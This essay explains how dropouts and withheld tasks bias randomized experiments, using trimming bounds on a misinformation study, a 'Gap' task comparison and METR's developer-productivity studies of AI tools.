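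Even when both bounds are on the same side of zero, the sign of the effect can remain uncertain. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment in which more people dropped out of some arms than others. For one of its main comparisons, the estimate was +0.23 and the trimming bounds were +0.05 to +0.43, but the confidence interval for those bounds ran from −0.28 to +0.76, which includes zero. The researchers couldn't narrow the bounds with background information, because 86 of the 91 people who dropped out withdrew in a way that hid their demographics.

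Trimming also deals only with the missing plans. At Gap, the control arm worked in the morning and the treatment arm in the afternoon, so a slower network or more tired staff could have lowered the treatment arm's scores. The difference of 0.81 standard deviations is nearly three times the largest time-of-day effect that Farach and colleagues found in research on mental performance. Tiredness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but they accept that they can't rule out other differences between the sessions.

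Another concern is that the grader tended to give longer documents higher scores. Control plans averaged 740 words and treatment plans 454. Adjusting for length cuts the difference by a third, to −3.34 (coincidentally the same figure as the upper bound). But the protocol may have led to shorter plans by leaving less time for writing, in which case the adjustment removes part of the protocol's effect.

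There is strong evidence that the pairs who would hand in a plan in either arm did worse in the treatment arm, and somewhat weaker evidence that the protocol was the cause. A manager choosing between the two ways of working would also want to know that 26 treatment pairs produced no plan, compared with four control pairs.

### Why the result for the second task does not

On the second task, 68% of the responses got full marks, which left little room for the averages to differ. The treatment arm averaged 18.1 points and the control arm 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. After seeing how many scores were at the maximum, Farach and colleagues also compared the share of responses with full marks. The share was 67 of 87 (77.0%) in the treatment arm and 76 of 123 (61.8%) in the control arm, a statistically significant difference of about 15 percentage points.

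The control arm handed in 36 more responses, so the analyst drops 36 of its 123 results, or 29.3%:

| Control responses dropped | Full marks among the other 87 | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 of 123 (61.8%) | +15 points |
| 36 without full marks | 76 of 87 (87.4%) | −10 points |
| 36 with full marks | 40 of 87 (46.0%) | +31 points |

The thought-partner training could therefore have made full marks less likely among people who would have handed in a response either way. The bounds for the average score are −1.58 to +1.90 points, which also include zero.

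The trimming share is only slightly larger than on the first task, but the effect is much smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation compared with 0.81. For the lower bound to stay above zero, the treatment arm would have needed more responses with full marks than the control arm had in total, and it had nine fewer. Counting missing responses as failures reverses the result, since 35% of everyone in the treatment arm handed in a response with full marks, compared with 39% in the control arm, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

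Farach and colleagues also doubt the assumption behind these bounds, calling one-directional selection "less clear-cut" for the second task and advising extra caution. More than a third of the control arm handed in nothing, so there could be many people who would have finished only in the treatment arm. The thought-partner training might have kept some of them interested, for example, or they might have had to leave promptly after a morning session but not after an afternoon one. Without the assumption, as few as 8% of participants might have handed in a response whichever arm they were in, and the bounds would run from −100 to +100 points.

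### Developers who did not want to work without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal probability. The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

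METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first. It has data on more than 800 tasks, each assigned to AI allowed or AI disallowed. Negative figures mean that developers finished faster with AI:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
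| Late 2025 | 10 from the first experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participating developers said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others submitted tasks but left them unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

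### Losing tasks before and after the coin flip

An invented example shows why withholding a task and abandoning it have different consequences. A developer has 60 short tasks, which each take three hours by hand and two with AI, and 40 long tasks, which each take ten hours by hand and four with AI. Random assignment puts exactly half of the submitted tasks of each kind in each arm.

| What the developer does | Finished with AI | Finished without AI | Change in average time | Trimming bounds |
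|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes everything | 50 tasks, average 2.8 hours | 50 tasks, average 5.8 hours | −52% | −52% |
| Withholds the long tasks | 30 tasks, average 2 hours | 30 tasks, average 3 hours | −33% | −33% |
| Submits everything, but abandons long tasks when AI is disallowed | 50 tasks, average 2.8 hours | 30 tasks, average 3 hours | −7% | −33% to +11% |

When the developer withholds the long tasks, nothing in the data looks wrong. The arms are the same size, the developer finishes every task, and there is nothing to trim. The estimate of −33% is correct for the tasks in the experiment, because the coin flip still makes the two arms comparable. But the experiment now covers only short tasks, so it can't show that AI would have cut the total time for all of the developer's work by 52%.

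When the developer abandons long tasks after the coin flip, the arms are no longer comparable because only the AI arm still contains long tasks. An analyst who knows that each arm started with 50 tasks can bound the saving by dropping 20 of the AI arm's 50 task times. Dropping the longest leaves an average of two hours, and dropping the shortest leaves 3.3 hours. The bounds contain the true saving of 33% on tasks that the developer would finish with or without AI, but not the 52%, because trimming also leaves out the long tasks.

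Refusing to join the study works like withholding tasks, except that it removes all of a developer's tasks. Both happen before random assignment, so they can't make the two arms differ, and comparing completion rates won't detect them, but they change which developers and tasks the study covers.

For tasks that METR's developers abandoned, trimming would require assuming that if they would finish a task without AI, they would also finish it with AI allowed. This is easier to believe than the same assumption for Gap's second task, because Becker and colleagues let developers work without AI on AI-allowed tasks if they preferred, so they could still finish a task any way they could have without AI. The assumption could still fail if, for instance, a developer gave up after letting an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself) make a mess of the code.

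The calculation also needs the number of tasks assigned to each arm and the number finished. METR has released its data, but neither its report nor a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives completion rates by arm. The developer who finished nothing in the no-AI arm has no tasks that would be finished with or without AI, at least among those assigned to that arm, so there is nothing to compare within that developer's work.

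Some tasks were also missing from the first experiment. Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If both arms had started with the same number of tasks and abandoned tasks explained the whole gap, an analyst would have to discard 19% of the times in the AI arm. Becker and colleagues judged that dropped tasks were unlikely to explain the slowdown, because it was similar among developers who had not accidentally dropped any, and the tasks that developers dropped on purpose showed no obvious bias.

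### Whether the new estimates understate the speedup

METR argues that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, because the missing developers expected the most from AI and the missing tasks were those developers expected it to speed up most. Abandoned tasks probably also lower the estimate, as in the invented example. METR adds that the losses seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

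This is a lower bound in a looser sense than the bounds in earlier sections, because it rests on an assumption about the missing tasks and the estimates have sampling error. Both confidence intervals for the second experiment extend to a 9% slowdown.

The assumption depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help. In the first experiment they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, when it had slowed them down. A developer who withholds a task because they think AI would do it ten times faster may be wrong. But people can misjudge the average benefit and still know which tasks benefit more, and TFD found some evidence that they do. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, it reduced the time taken by about 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD gives no margin of error for these figures, and the one-hour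 threshold was chosen partly because higher thresholds seemed to give larger differences.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing work. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained most, at 25%. The estimated speedup then rises from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Assuming that half of the tasks are missing goes well beyond METR's survey, in which up to half of the *developers* had withheld *some* tasks.

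A count of withheld tasks would allow a more careful calculation. Suppose developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI saved an average of 4% of the time per task on the ones they submitted. If AI would have saved at least as much on the withheld tasks, the average saving over all tasks is between 4% and 23%. The upper limit assumes that the withheld tasks would have taken no time with AI. METR could have asked developers to log every task before deciding whether to submit it, which would have supplied the count and a forecast for each withheld task.

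There were other problems besides missing tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one arm than in the other, so a difference in time didn't always mean they had worked faster or slower. The change from +19% for the 16 developers in the first experiment to −18% for the ten who returned is therefore weak evidence about how much AI tools improved in between. METR still thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

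### Designs that give people less reason to avoid a task

METR lists six ways to continue the research. Three are experiments, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Design | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people might join and finish their tasks | Developers could still withhold tasks |
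| Fixed tasks that the researchers choose | Developers couldn't withhold tasks | People could still refuse to join or fail to finish, and the tasks may not resemble their usual work |
| Random assignment of developers, who then use AI for everything or nothing | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise |

The other three methods are observing how developers already use AI, surveying them about it, and testing what AI agents can do by themselves. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they also lack a randomly assigned group working without it.

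METR has since tried some of these approaches. In May 2026, it published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the change was so large. The same month, in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, it distinguished AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the new tasks they choose because they have AI, and on the value of their work. These effects can differ widely. A developer with AI may take on projects that would not be worth doing by hand, and an experiment that uses only the old tasks would miss that benefit.

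METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

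Participants in this pilot couldn't withhold tasks, and they never had to work without AI, which was the main reason developers had given for not taking part. Unfinished work can also be scored, because the outcome is a program's running time, which researchers can measure at any point. However, the pilot compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, which was the aim of the developers' experiment.
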